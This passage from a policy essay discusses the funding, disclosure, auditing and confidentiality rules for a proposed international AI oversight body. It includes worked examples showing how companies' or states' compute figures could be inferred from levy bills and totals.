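|---|---|---|
| State contributions | Sum due, sum paid and date of payment for each state | None, if the sum depends on national income |
| Company levy | Names of payers, total raised and each bill within a range | Exact bills that would reveal secret figures |
| Formula | Every rule, exemption and data source, with a worked example | Each company's unpublished revenue or compute |
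| Donations | Donor, amount, purpose and any conditions | None |
| Arrears | Who owes what, for how long, and the reason for any leniency | Sensitive details of a payer's finances |
| Spending | Costs by programme, country and major supplier | Details that would give away a planned inspection |
| Audit | The auditor's full opinion and the body's response | An annex with the companies' figures |

Donations need stricter disclosure rules than levies because a donor chooses how much to give and what for, and those choices may reveal what it wants. A formula determines what each levy payer owes, so outsiders mainly need to know that the body applied the formula correctly. The accounts should also show earmarked money separately within each programme. Otherwise, a $40 million evaluation programme could look independent even if one donor had supplied $30 million of the money and chosen which risks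 to test.

The proposed Global Fund for AI would publish each contribution but only its total spending. A reader could see that a cloud company had given $50 million, but not whether the fund had spent $40 million on that company's services. Publishing payments to major suppliers would fix this.

An outside auditor should check how the levy formula is applied as well as the institution's accounts. Members could appoint a national audit office for a fixed term, with a second office from another region to review its work. The auditors would recalculate a random sample of bills and report how many were wrong and by how much. This audit would also partly provide the safeguards that companies wanted from the Cali Fund.

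### Keeping sensitive figures confidential

Listed companies already publish their revenue, but compute figures are more sensitive. A rival can infer from the size of a training run how ambitious the next model is, and a country's total compute can indicate its military capacity.

Hiding a company's compute while publishing its bill would not work. If the oversight body's budget is $200 million, the total training compute is 10²⁸ operations and a developer's bill is $10 million, anyone can calculate the developer's compute:

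($10 million ÷ $200 million) × 10²⁸ = 5 × 10²⁶ operations

The body could instead publish that the bill was between $5 million and $15 million, which would show only that the developer used between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations. It could release exact figures two years later. At the recent pace of growth, frontier runs would by then use about 16 times as much compute, so the old figures would be less useful to competitors.

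Totals can also reveal individual figures if there are few payers. With only two, each could subtract its own compute from the total to find the other's. Statistical offices guard against a similar problem by checking how closely the second-largest contributor to a total could estimate the largest. If the total is T, the largest figure x₁ and the second-largest x₂, the possible error as a share of the largest is

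(T − x₁ − x₂) / x₁

Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. If the body published the total, China could subtract its own figure and use the remainder as an estimate of the American one. That estimate would be too high by only 10 ÷ 75, or about 13 percent. If members had agreed that any such estimate must be off by at least 15 percent, the body could not publish the total.

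Under an apportioned charge, a developer can work out everyone's combined compute from the budget, its own compute and its own bill, even if the public accounts leave out the total. A rate charge avoids this only if the body also keeps the levy's total yield secret, which would defeat much of the purpose of open accounts. It seems better to accept that payers will learn the total and to make sure there are enough of them to protect each one's confidentiality.

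Developers could send their figures to a small measurement office, separate from the inspectors and from member states' delegates. The office would check the figures against audited accounts, cloud bills and power records, calculate what each developer owes, and give the finance staff only the amounts to collect. Outside auditors would then examine the confidential records and publish their opinion. Staff who leaked a figure should face dismissal and prosecution, which would require member states to change their own laws.

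The IAEA keeps states' detailed declarations confidential but publishes its overall conclusions and the quantities of nuclear material under safeguards. An AI body could do the same with commercial compute. If a state refused to report its military computing, the body could charge it based on an outside estimate from chip imports and electricity use, set high enough that the state saved no money by staying secret. The body would name the state in its public accounts and mark its bill as an estimate, so other governments would know which states' figures had not been checked.
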